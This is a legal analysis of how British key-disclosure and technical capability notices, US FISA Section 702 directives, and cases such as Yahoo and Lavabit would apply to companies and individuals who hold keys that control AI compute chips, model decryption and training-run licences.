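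The government is right that section 258A alone lets a company launch whatever it likes after giving proper notice. But the code also explains that if the Home Secretary wants to stop a launch, she uses the other notices. If a TCN arrives before the launch, the company must either comply with it or refer it and come under the freeze, and the new protection has to wait in both cases. That comes close to the veto Apple described, and every stage is secret, although the Home Secretary must consult the company and a Judicial Commissioner must approve the TCN.

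The Secretary of State could already serve a technical capability notice (TCN) before 2024, but often did not know that a security change was coming. A company that disputed the notice could also continue its redesign during the dispute. The 2024 Act addressed both problems. The government's case depends on considering the notification notice separately from the powers it helps the Secretary of State use in time.

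The warning about security updates is only partly right. The duty to notify exempts repairs to faulty software, so a company can fix a security flaw the day it finds one, but it does not exempt new protections, which were Apple's concern.

The worry that the duty will affect users in other countries is justified where a company ships one product worldwide. Section 258A covers the operator's services and systems without limiting them to British users. If such a company delays a feature for the Home Secretary, it delays it for everyone unless it makes a separate British version, as Apple in effect did when it withdrew Advanced Data Protection in the UK. One question in Apple's pending case is whether a TCN can dictate a company's security features at all.

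The Home Office also argued that the notices regime had operated for decades "without a demonstrable impact on innovation". Any company that had shelved a feature because of a notice would have the best evidence of such an impact, but the secrecy requirement forbids it to disclose this.

### A split key, announced in advance

Suppose a British cloud company rents AI chips to 50,000 customers. It encrypts their stored data and trained models under one master key, which it has used to answer warrants. It now wants to switch to threshold control, where three of five keyholders must cooperate to decrypt anything. It would hold one key, and independent bodies abroad would hold the other four. Once the new system worked, it would destroy the old master key. The dates below are invented, but the time limits come from the regulations and the code.

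| Date | Event | What the Home Secretary can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The company receives a notification notice that covers its key management | Require warning of changes, and nothing more |
| 1 April | The company reports that it will split the key on 1 September and destroy the old one on 30 September | Ask for more information by 15 April and assess the effect |
| 4 May | She starts consulting the company about a TCN | Negotiate, but not stop the change |
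| 2 August | With a Judicial Commissioner's approval, she gives the company a TCN that requires it to remain able to decrypt customers' data by itself | Enforce the notice by injunction |
| 16 August | The company refers the TCN back to her | Enforce the freeze by injunction |
| 1 September | The planned date passes and the company still has its single key | Keep the freeze in place |
| 13 January 2028 | The Technical Advisory Board and the Commissioner report | Decide within 30 days |
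| 11 February 2028 | The 180 days end | Revoke the TCN or, if the Investigatory Powers Commissioner approves, confirm or vary it |

If she confirms the TCN, it runs until 1 August 2029, two years after she gave it, and she can then renew it with a Judicial Commissioner's approval.

Until 2 August the company is free to go ahead, so the outcome depends on whether the Home Secretary can consult, draft the TCN and get it approved in time. Five months' warning probably gives her enough time. Three weeks might not, but she could then ask a court for an injunction, arguing that three weeks is not a reasonable time for such a large change. Without a notification notice, she might learn of the plan only when customers did.

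A late TCN could still have some effect. If it arrived on 6 September, the company would already have split the key but not yet destroyed the old master key, and a referral would bar it from doing so. If the TCN arrived after the old key was destroyed on 30 September, the Home Secretary would have to order the company to build a new way in.

The company could make a secret intervention easier to spot by telling its customers in March that it will split the key on 1 September. The gag does not prevent this announcement, because the plan is the company's own. If the key were not split on that date, the customers and the four future keyholders would know that something had gone wrong, although the company couldn't explain what.

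The result is less clear for a key that only signs chip licences. A TCN is poorly suited to such a key, but a national security notice might require the company to sign particular licences on request. The company could refer that notice for review and would not have to sign in the meantime. But during the review, the freeze bars changes that would reduce the company's ability to assist with "any warrant, authorisation or notice" under the Act, which on a literal reading includes the national security notice. Splitting the signing key would be such a change, so the company might have to keep the key whole until the review ended. The company could reply that the Home Office has always described the freeze as preserving access that existed before the notice, and that the government never had access to its signatures.

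## Orders that make individuals disclose keys

The British notices described so far go to companies that carry or store communications, and someone who keeps one key of a shared lock on a smartcard at home is unlikely to count as one. Part III of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* (RIPA), in force since October 2007, matters more to that person. It lets police forces, intelligence agencies and other public bodies order whoever holds the key to encrypted data to make the data readable, and in some cases to hand over the key. IPCO, the office of the judges who supervise surveillance, gives the example of a suspect who must provide a phone password, but notices can also go to organisations and to people who are not suspects.

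### Who can order disclosure

Section 49 applies only to data that the authorities have lawfully obtained or are likely to obtain, for instance by seizing a laptop or intercepting messages. The official must reasonably believe that the recipient has the key, and must have no other practicable way of reading the data. The demand must be proportionate, and necessary for national security, preventing or detecting crime, the country's economic well-being or a public body's statutory work. The notice must describe the data, state its grounds and allow a reasonable time to comply.

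In most police cases a judge gives permission, or in Scotland a sheriff. Schedule 2 to the Act also allows other routes. For example, if the data was obtained under a warrant, whoever issued the warrant can give permission, and for an intelligence agency that may be a minister. According to IPCO's report on 2017, the authority must also get written advice from the National Technical Assistance Centre, the government's decryption specialists, before serving a notice.

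The Act provides no special appeal against a notice. The best-known challenge came from two men who refused to comply and raised their objections after prosecutors charged them.

If several people in a company have the key, the notice must normally go to a director or another senior officer. The authority can give it to a junior employee only if it can't reasonably reach anyone more senior, or if notifying a senior officer would defeat the purpose of the notice. Someone who holds a key independently doesn't have this protection.

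### Readable data or the key itself

Under section 50, someone who receives a notice and has both the data and the key can usually choose to hand over either the readable data or the key. They must hand over the key if they don't have the data, if decryption also needs another key that they lack, or if the notice expressly states that only the key will satisfy it.

The rule about a missing second key affects threshold control. Suppose five people each hold a share of a decryption key, and any three of them together can decrypt the data. None of them can produce readable data alone. But the Act's definition of a key includes something that opens data only in combination with other keys, so each holder would probably have to surrender their share.

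An official who wants to insist on the key needs higher approval, which in a police case must come from a chief constable or an officer of similar standing. The approver must believe that, because of special circumstances, the purpose of the notice would be defeated without a demand for the key. The approver must also weigh what other data the key protects and what harm its disclosure would do to the recipient's business.

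### Secrecy and the tipping-off offence

Section 54 of RIPA allows a notice to include a secrecy requirement only where the authorities need it to protect an investigation, their methods or someone's safety, and whoever gave permission for the notice must agree to it. The requirement binds the recipient and everyone else who learns of the notice, and it covers the notice's existence, its contents and anything done to comply. FIPR's *SECRECY REQUIREMENT*, a specimen notice published by a British think tank, opens with an instruction to read the secrecy paragraph immediately.

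The recipient may still talk to a lawyer, as the digital-rights group Open Rights Group notes, but may not tell anyone else, including the other keyholders. A company with a notification notice does not clearly have this right to talk to a lawyer. Breaking the secrecy requirement is an offence called tipping-off, with a maximum sentence of five years.

The recipient of a notice has a defence to tipping-off if the disclosure came entirely from software designed to show that a key is no longer secure, and if the recipient could not reasonably have been expected to prevent it after getting the notice. A log run by someone else that automatically publishes every use of a key might qualify. A weekly "all is well" message that the keyholder deliberately stops sending probably would not, because the keyholder could have kept sending it.

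### Refusing, or no longer having the key

Anyone who knowingly fails to comply faces up to two years in prison, or up to five in cases involving national security or child indecency. In an ordinary criminal case, warning a fellow keyholder carries a higher maximum penalty than refusing to hand over the key.

Section 53 allows for the possibility that a recipient has lost the key. If the prosecution shows that the defendant had the key at any time before the notice, the court presumes that the defendant still has it, unless the defendant produces enough evidence to put the matter in doubt. The prosecution must then prove possession beyond reasonable doubt. Someone who destroyed a smartcard in front of witnesses a year earlier is in a stronger position than someone who claims to have forgotten a password last week and has to persuade a jury.

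Under section 50, someone who no longer has the key must still hand over any information that would help the authorities find it or read the data, such as the location of a backup.

### How often the authorities use the power

The most complete public figures are old and come from an early official report to Parliament, which EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, describes in *People convicted in UK for refusing to surrender cryptographic keys*. Investigators made 26 applications and got permission for 17. They served 15 notices, and 11 recipients failed to comply. Prosecutors brought seven charges and had won two convictions, though some of the other cases may still have been in progress. The investigations concerned terrorism, child indecency and domestic extremism.

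IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* counts 139 approvals in that year, up from 66 in 2018, and attributes the rise to suspects' better security and wider police awareness of the power. It also reports that no applications were refused. The number of approvals does not show how many recipients obeyed. The statistics chapter of IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) covers 363,656 warrants and authorisations but gives no separate count for section 49.

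These numbers don't show how likely a person who refuses today is to go to prison. They also leave out anyone who gives up a password when an officer merely mentions the power. In 2008, The Register quoted a suspicion that police were already using the threat this way.

### The right not to incriminate oneself

The leading British case is R v S and A (*S & Anor, R v*), decided by the Court of Appeal in 2008. Prosecutors accused the two men of helping a third to escape a control order, a set of restrictions on a terrorism suspect. Police found S alone in a room with a computer on which somebody seemed to have typed part of the key to an encrypted file. S and A both received notices demanding their keys and refused, arguing that the law could not force them to help convict themselves.

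The trial judge rejected the argument because the files existed independently of the defendants' minds. The Court of Appeal agreed about the files, and compared an encryption key to the key of a locked drawer that the police already have. But unlike him, it held that being forced to reveal that you know a password can incriminate you, because it suggests that you knew what was on the computer.

The judges nevertheless thought the privilege against self-incrimination had a "very limited" role here. It would matter only if the files turned out to be incriminating. In that case, the trial judge could keep the jury from hearing how the prosecution had opened them. The judges dismissed the appeals.

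The privilege against self-incrimination would help most compute keyholders even less. It protects people from convicting themselves, and a keyholder whose card helps to unlock somebody else's AI model is normally a witness who has committed no crime.

### Keys that only make signatures

Section 49(9) bars notices from requiring disclosure of a key that is intended only for generating electronic signatures and "has not in fact been used for any other purpose". If the holder has used the key to decrypt a single message, the exclusion no longer applies, even if the scheme's rules reserved the key for signing.

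A key that has only ever signed chip licences fits the exclusion well. The rest of section 49 supports this reading, because a notice must concern data that the authorities want to read, and a licence that starts a training run doesn't make any data readable. Part III therefore gives no power to order someone to sign a licence or withhold a signature. As written, it does not apply to someone who holds only a signing key for AI compute.

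There are two weak points, and published case law does not appear to have tested either. The first is that the exclusion covers disclosing a key but does not mention using one. If a signed licence causes a chip to decrypt a stored model, and one person can sign that licence alone, a government lawyer might demand the decrypted model without demanding the signing key. Threshold control largely removes this risk because one person's signature is not enough to decrypt the model.

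A smartcard's PIN is harder to classify. If police have seized a card, the secret key inside is data they can't read, and they might demand the PIN as the key to it. A PIN that only authorises signatures should fall within the exclusion. But some cards use the same PIN for a signing key and a decryption key, and that PIN plainly has another use. If the card never releases its secret key, the holder has a further argument, since entering the PIN would not make the secret key readable.

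### How other places treat individuals

Many countries have a comparable offence. The table gives the maximum penalties for an individual who refuses.

| Place and law | Who | What | Penalty | Exemptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: RIPA, Part III | Anyone reasonably believed to have the key | Readable data, sometimes the key | 2 years, or 5 in national security and child indecency cases | Keys used only for signatures |
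| France: article 434-15-2 of the penal code | Anyone who knows how to decrypt something that may have served to prepare or commit a crime | Hand over the decryption key or use it | 3 years and €270,000, or 5 years and €450,000 if compliance could have prevented a crime or limited its effects | Limited to decryption |
| Australia: section 3LA of the Crimes Act 1914 | Suspects, owners and users of a device, their staff and contractors, and system administrators | Any reasonable and necessary help to reach, copy or read data | 5 years, or 10 for serious offences; fines are also possible | A magistrate must make the order; no exclusion for signing keys |
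| India: section 69 of the Information Technology Act 2000 | Subscribers, online intermediaries and anyone in charge of a computer | Access, interception, decryption and stored information | 7 years and a fine | The government makes the order; no exclusion for signing keys |
| Hong Kong: national security rules, as reported in March 2026 | People connected with a device in a national security investigation | Passwords or help with decryption | 1 year and HK$100,000 | None reported for signing keys |
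| United States: subpoenas and court orders | Suspects and witnesses | A passcode or an unlocked device | Jail for contempt of court, usually capped at 18 months for witnesses | The Fifth Amendment, on which courts disagree |

France's Constitutional Council upheld the French offence in 2018, reasoning much as the British court did that the data already exists independently of the suspect's will. A signing key seems to fall outside the offence because it decrypts nothing. The Australian and Indian provisions aim at access to data, but they require assistance in broad terms, so a prosecutor could argue that signing something is assistance if the signature unlocks a computer the state wants to search.

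The Hong Kong rules need the most caution because this account relies on press reports, not the published text. According to those reports, the power extends to travellers who are only changing planes.

In the United States, the Fifth Amendment protects people from being compelled to testify against themselves. Courts agree that the state can seize a device, but they disagree about whether revealing a passcode is testimony. They also disagree about an exception called the foregone conclusion doctrine, under which a person can be made to produce something if the government would learn nothing new from it.

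The highest courts of Massachusetts, New Jersey and Illinois have allowed orders to unlock devices as long as the government knows that the person knows the passcode. The federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia and the Supreme Court of Indiana have also required the government to already know what files it will find. Pennsylvania's highest court has refused to apply the foregone-conclusion exception to passwords. The US Supreme Court declined to settle the question in 2021.

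In 2008 the Court of Appeal cited the American case *In re Boucher*, in which a judge had refused to enforce a demand for a password. In 2009 a more senior judge in the same case ordered the suspect to produce an unencrypted copy of his drive.

### Why a person is a weaker point than a company

A company cannot be imprisoned, and Apple could withdraw a feature, hire barristers and keep trading while it fought its British notice. An individual who refuses a RIPA notice risks a criminal record and prison, and has to find and pay a lawyer before the deadline expires. Most people would comply, so it would be unreasonable to design a lock that relies on them refusing.

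Some people refuse to comply even when jailed. In 2015, a court jailed Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police sergeant, for contempt after he refused to decrypt hard drives in a child-abuse investigation. He stayed in jail for more than four years without a conviction, until an appeals court ruled in 2020 that federal law allowed only 18 months, and he never decrypted the drives. But Rawls was a suspect protecting himself from a possible long sentence, and a volunteer protecting the integrity of a licensing scheme has much less reason to endure jail.

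Travellers are subject to the law of whichever country's airport they are in. British officers can question people at ports under Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000 without suspecting them of anything, and the Open Rights Group notes that police have used this power to compel passwords. Muhammad Rabbani, the director of the campaign group Cage, refused to give his passwords at Heathrow in 2016. A court convicted him the next year and gave him a conditional discharge. A 2019 law created a similar power to counter hostile states. According to IPCO's 2024 report, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner now approves the copying of devices seized under that law. Neither power excludes signing keys, as RIPA does.

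A state can pressure a keyholder through their family, a form of leverage that no statute mentions. The keyholder may live safely abroad while parents or children remain within reach of the government that wants the signature. If a large organisation knows about the pressure, it can move the decision to an office where nobody has such ties.

Individuals usually fall outside laws written for telecommunications operators, and in the United States they have a Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, which companies lack. But that privilege may not protect someone who holds a smartcard on an organisation's behalf. In *Braswell v United States* (1988) the Supreme Court ruled that a person who keeps a company's records must produce them even if doing so incriminates them personally. A prosecutor could argue that the same rule covers an official smartcard.

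### One smartcard in a shared scheme

Suppose a large group of AI chips runs only with licences signed by three of five keyholders. One keyholder is a retired engineer in Leeds who keeps her smartcard in a safe at home. The police want access to a model that a customer trained on the chips, so they search her house under a warrant and take the card.

If the card only signs licences, section 49(9) gives her good grounds to refuse the PIN. The police have the card, but it probably locks itself after a few wrong guesses. An ordinary search warrant carries no gag, so she can phone the other four keyholders the same afternoon and they can replace her key. Until they do, a state that wanted to block the chips would have to stop only two more keyholders, and it would have stopped the first without using any power to demand keys.

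Suppose the card also holds her share of the key that decrypts the model, protected by the same PIN. The police have lawfully copied the encrypted model from a data centre. With a judge's permission, they serve her a section 49 notice that demands the share and requires secrecy. She cannot produce the readable model alone, so she has to give up what she has. Once she discloses the PIN, the police can also sign a licence with her card, although the notice was about reading data. She may tell her lawyer, but if she warns the other keyholders she risks five years in prison.

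The police need two more shares to open the model. If two other keyholders live in Britain, officers can repeat the procedure with each of them, and none will know about the others' orders. If the rest live abroad, the police need help from a foreign government or have to wait until the keyholders travel to Britain. Where the keyholders live therefore matters more here than any one keyholder's courage.

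Before the search, she could have put her signing and decryption keys on separate cards with separate PINs, so that a notice about the model would not have exposed her signature. She could also have destroyed her share when she retired from the scheme, and had the destruction witnessed and recorded. But if the organisers had left a backup of the share in a bank vault and she knew which bank, the notice could still require her to name the bank.

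## Directives under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act

The United States also issues secret orders to communications companies, and they take effect faster than the British ones. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress enacted in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. The written order, called a directive, binds the company immediately, and a judge reviews it only if the company or the government goes to court. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but existing directives continue, probably until March 2027.

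### From a yearly approval to a directive

Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which hears surveillance cases in secret. The certification sets out how the agencies will choose targets, protect Americans' information and search what they collect. The agencies may target only people they reasonably believe to be abroad, and they may not target "US persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and most American companies.

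The court approves these procedures for up to a year at a time. It does not approve the targets, and the certification need not name the facilities where collection will take place. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a digest from anoni.net, cites official estimates of 349,823 targets in 2025. In an emergency, the two officials can start collecting first and send the court a certification within seven days.

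They can then direct an "electronic communication service provider" to help. Section 702, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, requires the provider to immediately give "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition" of foreign intelligence. The provider must keep the acquisition secret and disturb the target's service as little as possible.

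According to *FISA*, a CNN explainer (Grayer, 2026), phone and internet companies give the government access to traffic on the main lines of the internet, and email companies hand over messages sent to or from a particular address. A government oversight board also mentioned a "highly sensitive technique" that was new in 2022, but the public doesn't know what it is.

The government pays the provider at the prevailing rate, and nobody can sue the provider in an American court for help it gave under a directive. If a compute keyholder promised the other keyholders never to surrender its share of a decryption key, then gave up the share under a directive, they could not recover damages in an American court for the broken promise.

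### Challenging a directive

A provider can ask the FISC to change or cancel a directive. A judge first reviews the petition within five days and rejects it immediately if its arguments are frivolous. Otherwise the judge has 30 days to decide, but the court can extend these deadlines for good cause. The judge can read classified government submissions that the provider never sees. Either side can appeal to a special Court of Review and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

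The directive remains in full effect while a provider challenges it, whereas a British company need not carry out the disputed parts of a notice during a review. But a directive is not a court order, so disobeying one is not contempt of court. If a provider refuses, the Attorney General has to ask the FISC to compel it, and the judge again has 30 days to decide. A company can therefore hold out for some weeks before it faces a penalty.

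### How secret a directive is

Section 702 has no separate clause that bans disclosure. Directives are secret because they are classified and because the provider must help in a way that protects the secrecy of the acquisition. The provider must keep any records of its help under government-approved security procedures. The duty has no end date, and petitions to the court are sealed.

Companies may publish the number of national security demands they receive only in broad bands, the lowest of which starts at zero. A compute keyholder that has received one directive could therefore report the same band as one that has received none. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact numbers and lost in a federal appeals court in 2023.

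The gag on national security letters is easier to lift. The FBI uses these letters to demand customer records, such as billing details, without a judge's approval. The letters don't give it access to the content of messages. The gag applies only if a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure could harm, for instance, an investigation or someone's safety. Recipients may tell a lawyer and the people whose help they need to comply.

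Since 2015 a recipient who objects to the gag can notify the FBI, which then has 30 days to ask a court to uphold it. The FBI must also reconsider the gag when the investigation closes or reaches its third anniversary. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a letter in 2004 and could not reveal everything it demanded until 2015.

A national security letter reaches only records, so it poses little threat to a signing key or a decryption key, though it could reveal who has applied for licences. A Section 702 directive can demand far more. Unlike the letter, it comes with neither automatic review nor explicit permission to consult a lawyer, although the right to petition a court would mean little without a lawyer.

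### Yahoo's secret refusal

Yahoo fought similar directives for most of a year without the public's knowledge. The government served them in late 2007 under the Protect America Act, a temporary law that preceded Section 702. Yahoo refused to comply because the government had no warrants for the accounts it wanted to monitor, and the government then asked the FISC to compel it.

The Protect America Act expired in February 2008, before the judge had ruled. The court decided that the directives remained in effect and that it could still enforce them, and in April it ordered Yahoo to comply. When Yahoo refused to comply while it appealed, the government asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. Four weeks of refusal would have cost about $26 million, and eight weeks about $446 million. Yahoo began to comply in May, while its appeal was pending.

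The Court of Review ruled against Yahoo in August 2008. It accepted that the company could raise its customers' rights under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. But it held that the government needs no warrant to collect foreign intelligence from people it reasonably believes to be abroad, and that the government's safeguards made this surveillance reasonable. Yahoo had argued that officials might misuse the power, but the judges declined to presume that they would.

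In January 2009 the court published the ruling without Yahoo's name. The government let Yahoo identify itself in 2013, after the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the surveillance. The public learned of the threatened fine only in September 2014, nearly seven years after the first directives, when officials released some 1,500 pages of the file.

The case is discouraging for a compute keyholder. Yahoo was a large company with specialist lawyers, and it delayed compliance by only about half a year. An organisation that exists to sign chip licences could hardly pay such a fine for a week. It would also be unable to tell the other keyholders why it had started to comply, and they would find out years after the training run had finished.

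### Who has counted as a provider since 2024

The definition of a provider already covered phone companies, email services, companies that offer data storage or processing to the public, and other communication services with access to messages. The law firm Alston & Bird concluded from that wording that Section 702 could apply to almost any company with operations in both the EU and the United States.

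In April 2024 the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act added another category. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, includes any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. It exempts organisations that serve primarily as hotels and similar lodgings, homes, community facilities or places that serve food. The definition also covers a provider's officers, employees, custodians (added in 2024) and agents.

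According to The New York Times, the change grew out of a secret dispute in which a data centre operator persuaded the FISC in 2022 that it was not a provider, and the Court of Review agreed. The Justice Department promised senators in 2024 that it would apply the new category only to the kind of company involved in that case. A later Attorney General could abandon that promise, because it is not in the statute.

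Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme who works at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, testified to Congress that the change lets the government compel "a dizzying range" of American organisations. The wording supports her, because even an operator that only rents out space and power can open the room where its customers' servers stand, and so has access to equipment that stores communications. A cloud company that rents out AI chips was probably a provider even before the change, since it offers data processing to the public.

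Even a body that only signs chip licences might count as an electronic communication service provider. Read literally, the definition covers it, because it provides a service and the laptop it signs on could store an email. But a judge might find that reading absurd, and the Justice Department has promised to apply the definition more narrowly. The same body would have a stronger defence under British law, where it could argue that it does not run a telecommunication system. Some bodies would still be safe in practice, because a directive is hard to enforce against an organisation with no American presence.

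The government could also serve a directive on an individual employee instead of the legal department. For example, it could serve the person who keeps a cloud company's key on a smartcard, since that person is an employee and perhaps a custodian.

### Why the statute lapsed

Congress had set Section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026. *H.R. 8322* (Congress, 2026) extended it to 30 April, and a second extension (Congress, 2026) moved the date to 12 June. The House passed the second extension by 261 votes to 111 after longer renewals had failed (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026). Members of both parties wanted intelligence and law enforcement officers to need a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans.

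Before the June deadline, President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing official without national security experience, as temporary Director of National Intelligence. Many Democrats then refused to vote for an extension. The House failed to pass one, and Section 702 expired.

Collection continues under transition rules that Congress wrote in case the law lapsed. These rules, printed in the notes to the U.S. Code, keep every order, authorisation and directive in force until its own expiry date. They also preserve the court's powers and the providers' immunity. The April extension reworded the rules so that they would apply whatever the repeal date.

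The FISC approved the latest certification in March 2026, so members of Congress and the Brennan Center expect collection to be lawful until 17 March 2027. The public relies on officials and lawmakers for that date because the court's order remains classified. In the spring, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish the order within 15 days, but it was still unpublished on 4 December, according to the anoni.net digest.

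### Must providers still comply?

Before the lapse, several lawmakers doubted that companies would keep cooperating. In CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called this "a high-risk proposition". He said a couple of major companies had threatened to stop cooperating when the law nearly expired in 2024, because they feared losing their immunity. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, also warned that providers might refuse. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported similar hints from phone carriers.

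Goitein, Senator Dick Durbin and Representative Jamie Raskin disagreed, arguing that existing approvals remained enforceable until March. Goitein cited Yahoo's defeat and said Congress had since strengthened the transition rules.

The second view is legally much stronger. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) finds that the transition rules preserve the directives, the immunity and the government's power to seek a contempt ruling, so the fear of lawsuits has little basis. The Yahoo precedent is slightly weaker than Goitein suggests, because the Court of Review upheld the 2008 order without discussing whether the lower court still had jurisdiction. A company could raise the jurisdiction question again, but the present rules answer it more clearly than the 2008 ones did.

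Warner opposed the extension because of Pulte, so his warning was not simply an argument for a quick renewal. Still, collection has continued since June and no company has announced a refusal, though the petitions in such a case would be sealed, as Yahoo's were, and the public might not hear of it until the 2030s.

It is less clear whether the government can issue a directive to a company that had none before 12 June. The transition rules keep the whole of the old title in force "with respect to" a continuing authorisation, including the power to issue directives. A government lawyer would say that this still allows new directives, but a company could reply that the rules only preserve what already existed. A new compute keyholder would be among the first companies affected by this uncertainty.

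### The fight over renewal

In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the Director of the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702. Democrats had just won both chambers in the midterm elections, and supporters of the programme wanted to act before the new Congress met in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach the renewal to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said renewing it the following year would produce "a very different 702".

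Senator Ron Wyden, a longstanding critic of the programme, told Sledge (2026) that he opposed a renewal without major reforms (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups asked Congress to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill. In early December negotiators were still working on that bill, and party leaders were considering merging it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. In the latest reports, it was still undecided whether the bill would include Section 702.

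The warrant requirement at the center of the Section 702 debate would protect Americans whose messages the agencies have already collected, but it would not change what a company has to hand over. A Senate bill, S. 3893, is more relevant to a compute keyholder because it would also narrow the definition of a provider.

If Congress does nothing, the government will have to use the older part of FISA after March. That part requires a separate court order for each target and probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This would greatly reduce the number of targets. But the orders can also require secret assistance from a carrier, a landlord, a custodian or any "other specified person", so a keyholder could receive one even if it doesn't count as a provider under Section 702.

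The government might also try to extend the present system by filing a new certification before the old one expires. Section 702 keeps an expiring authorisation in effect while the court considers its replacement, but it is uncertain whether that rule would allow a new certification after the repeal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government's authority for the programme ends when the current court approval expires, unless Congress acts.

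### Opening data and approving a training run

A Section 702 directive can demand only what the agencies need to acquire foreign intelligence about targets abroad. The government therefore could not use one to force a keyholder to license a large training run at an American laboratory. The laboratory is a US person and cannot be a target, and the keyholder's signature on the licence would give the agencies no information about anyone overseas.

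A directive is even less suited to forcing a block, because the provider must help with "a minimum of interference" in the service the target receives, and withholding a licence would shut that service down.

Section 702 is meant to give the government access to stored data. Suppose a foreign company trains a model on rented chips in Virginia, and an American cloud company holds the decryption key. If the foreign company is a lawful target, a directive could require the cloud company to hand over the foreign company's files, and probably the trained model too, since American surveillance law treats almost any transfer of data as a communication. The agencies would still need to be seeking foreign intelligence, such as information about another state's military plans, and not acting on commercial curiosity alone.

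Threshold control helps only if enough of the keyholders are outside American jurisdiction. If any three of five keyholders can together decrypt the model, and three of the five are American providers, the government can serve each of those three with a directive for its share, and none of them may tell the others.

If no keyholder has a key that opens the data, the provider has nothing readable to hand over. The government could then demand help in changing the system, and it is unclear how far "assistance" extends. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had secretly written software a year earlier to search all its customers' incoming mail for American intelligence. The New York Times later reported that the order came from a judge under another part of FISA. Yahoo called the Reuters story misleading. If the reports are broadly right, Yahoo complied without a fight with a much wider demand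 than the one it had fought in 2007.

Section 702 matters for signing keys because a chip accepts new software only if someone has signed it. The agencies might need firmware that copies a foreign customer's data before the chip encrypts it, and the manufacturer would have to sign that firmware. Unlike the British law on key disclosure, Section 702 has no exemption for signing keys. A government lawyer could make a good argument that the signature is "assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition". The manufacturer's best reply would be that writing and signing new software goes beyond helping with a service it already runs.

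Signing firmware under a directive could weaken the lock on the chips even if no one ordered a training run. The firmware only has to copy data, so a directive could not properly require it to skip the licence check as well. But no judge reads the directive unless someone objects, and the other keyholders cannot inspect firmware they do not know exists. The design can prevent this if the chips require several keyholders to sign firmware as well as licences, and if no state can compel enough of them to sign.

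The government also has one argument for compelling keyholders to grant an ordinary licence. If the agencies are watching a foreign customer through its use of American chips, and the keyholders refuse to renew its expiring licence, the surveillance ends. The government could therefore claim that renewal is assistance necessary for the acquisition. A keyholder could answer that the duty to help collect from a service does not include providing the service. No published decision settles the point. Even if the government won, the argument would work only for a foreign target already under surveillance, and only while the agencies were still learning something from it.

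## Demands for a master key or a signature: Lavabit, Apple and Telegram

Section 702 leaves open how far a duty to assist extends, and two American disputes under other laws came close to settling the question. In 2013 a court ordered Lavabit, a small email company, to hand over the keys that protected all its customers. In 2016 another court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would weaken the security of one phone. In 2017 a dispute began between Russia and the messaging service Telegram over keys that the company said it did not have.

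### Lavabit's five keys

According to the Fourth Circuit's judgment in the case, *In re Under Seal* (2014), Lavabit had about 400,000 users and a single owner, Ladar Levison. It stored paying customers' email in a form that, in theory, only the customer could read. It also encrypted the traffic between customers and its servers with SSL, a standard protocol that depends on a private key on the server. Anyone with a copy of that key can read the traffic as it passes, sometimes decrypt recordings of older traffic, and pose as the server. Lavabit had only five such keys, one for each email protocol it supported, so all its customers depended on the same few keys.

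On 28 June 2013 a magistrate judge allowed the FBI to attach a device to Lavabit's system to record one customer's metadata, such as whom he wrote to and when, but not the content of his messages. The court sealed the customer's name, but a badly redacted government document later revealed that he was Edward Snowden. Ladar Levison, Lavabit's owner, told the agents that he didn't want to defeat his own system. The judge issued a second order that day requiring Lavabit to provide unencrypted data. Levison ignored the FBI's calls for the next eleven days.

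In July Levison offered to collect the metadata himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days, or daily for another $1,500. The government refused, because it wanted the data in real time and could not check what he sent. It then got a warrant for the keys. Levison appeared in court without a lawyer and let the FBI install its device, but the device received only encrypted traffic and could not pick out the target's.

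On 1 August the district judge ordered Levison to hand over the keys by the following afternoon. The judge accepted that the government would not collect other customers' data, although the keys would make that possible. Just before the deadline Levison gave the FBI a largely illegible printout of the keys, eleven pages in 4-point type. The judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, and two days later Levison surrendered the keys in electronic form. The fine was a fiftieth of the daily amount the government had sought from Yahoo in 2008, but it was enough to make a company of Lavabit's size comply. By then the FBI had lost six weeks of data because of the delay.

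Levison then closed Lavabit. According to the ACLU of Virginia's *Challenge to Court Order for Encryption Key*, he thought the company could no longer claim to offer secure email. He announced publicly that he would not become "complicit in crimes against the American people" but did not give the specific reasons. The closure left no customers whose future traffic the keys could expose, but it could not protect traffic that someone had already recorded. The appeals judges mentioned the closure only in a footnote and did not penalize it.

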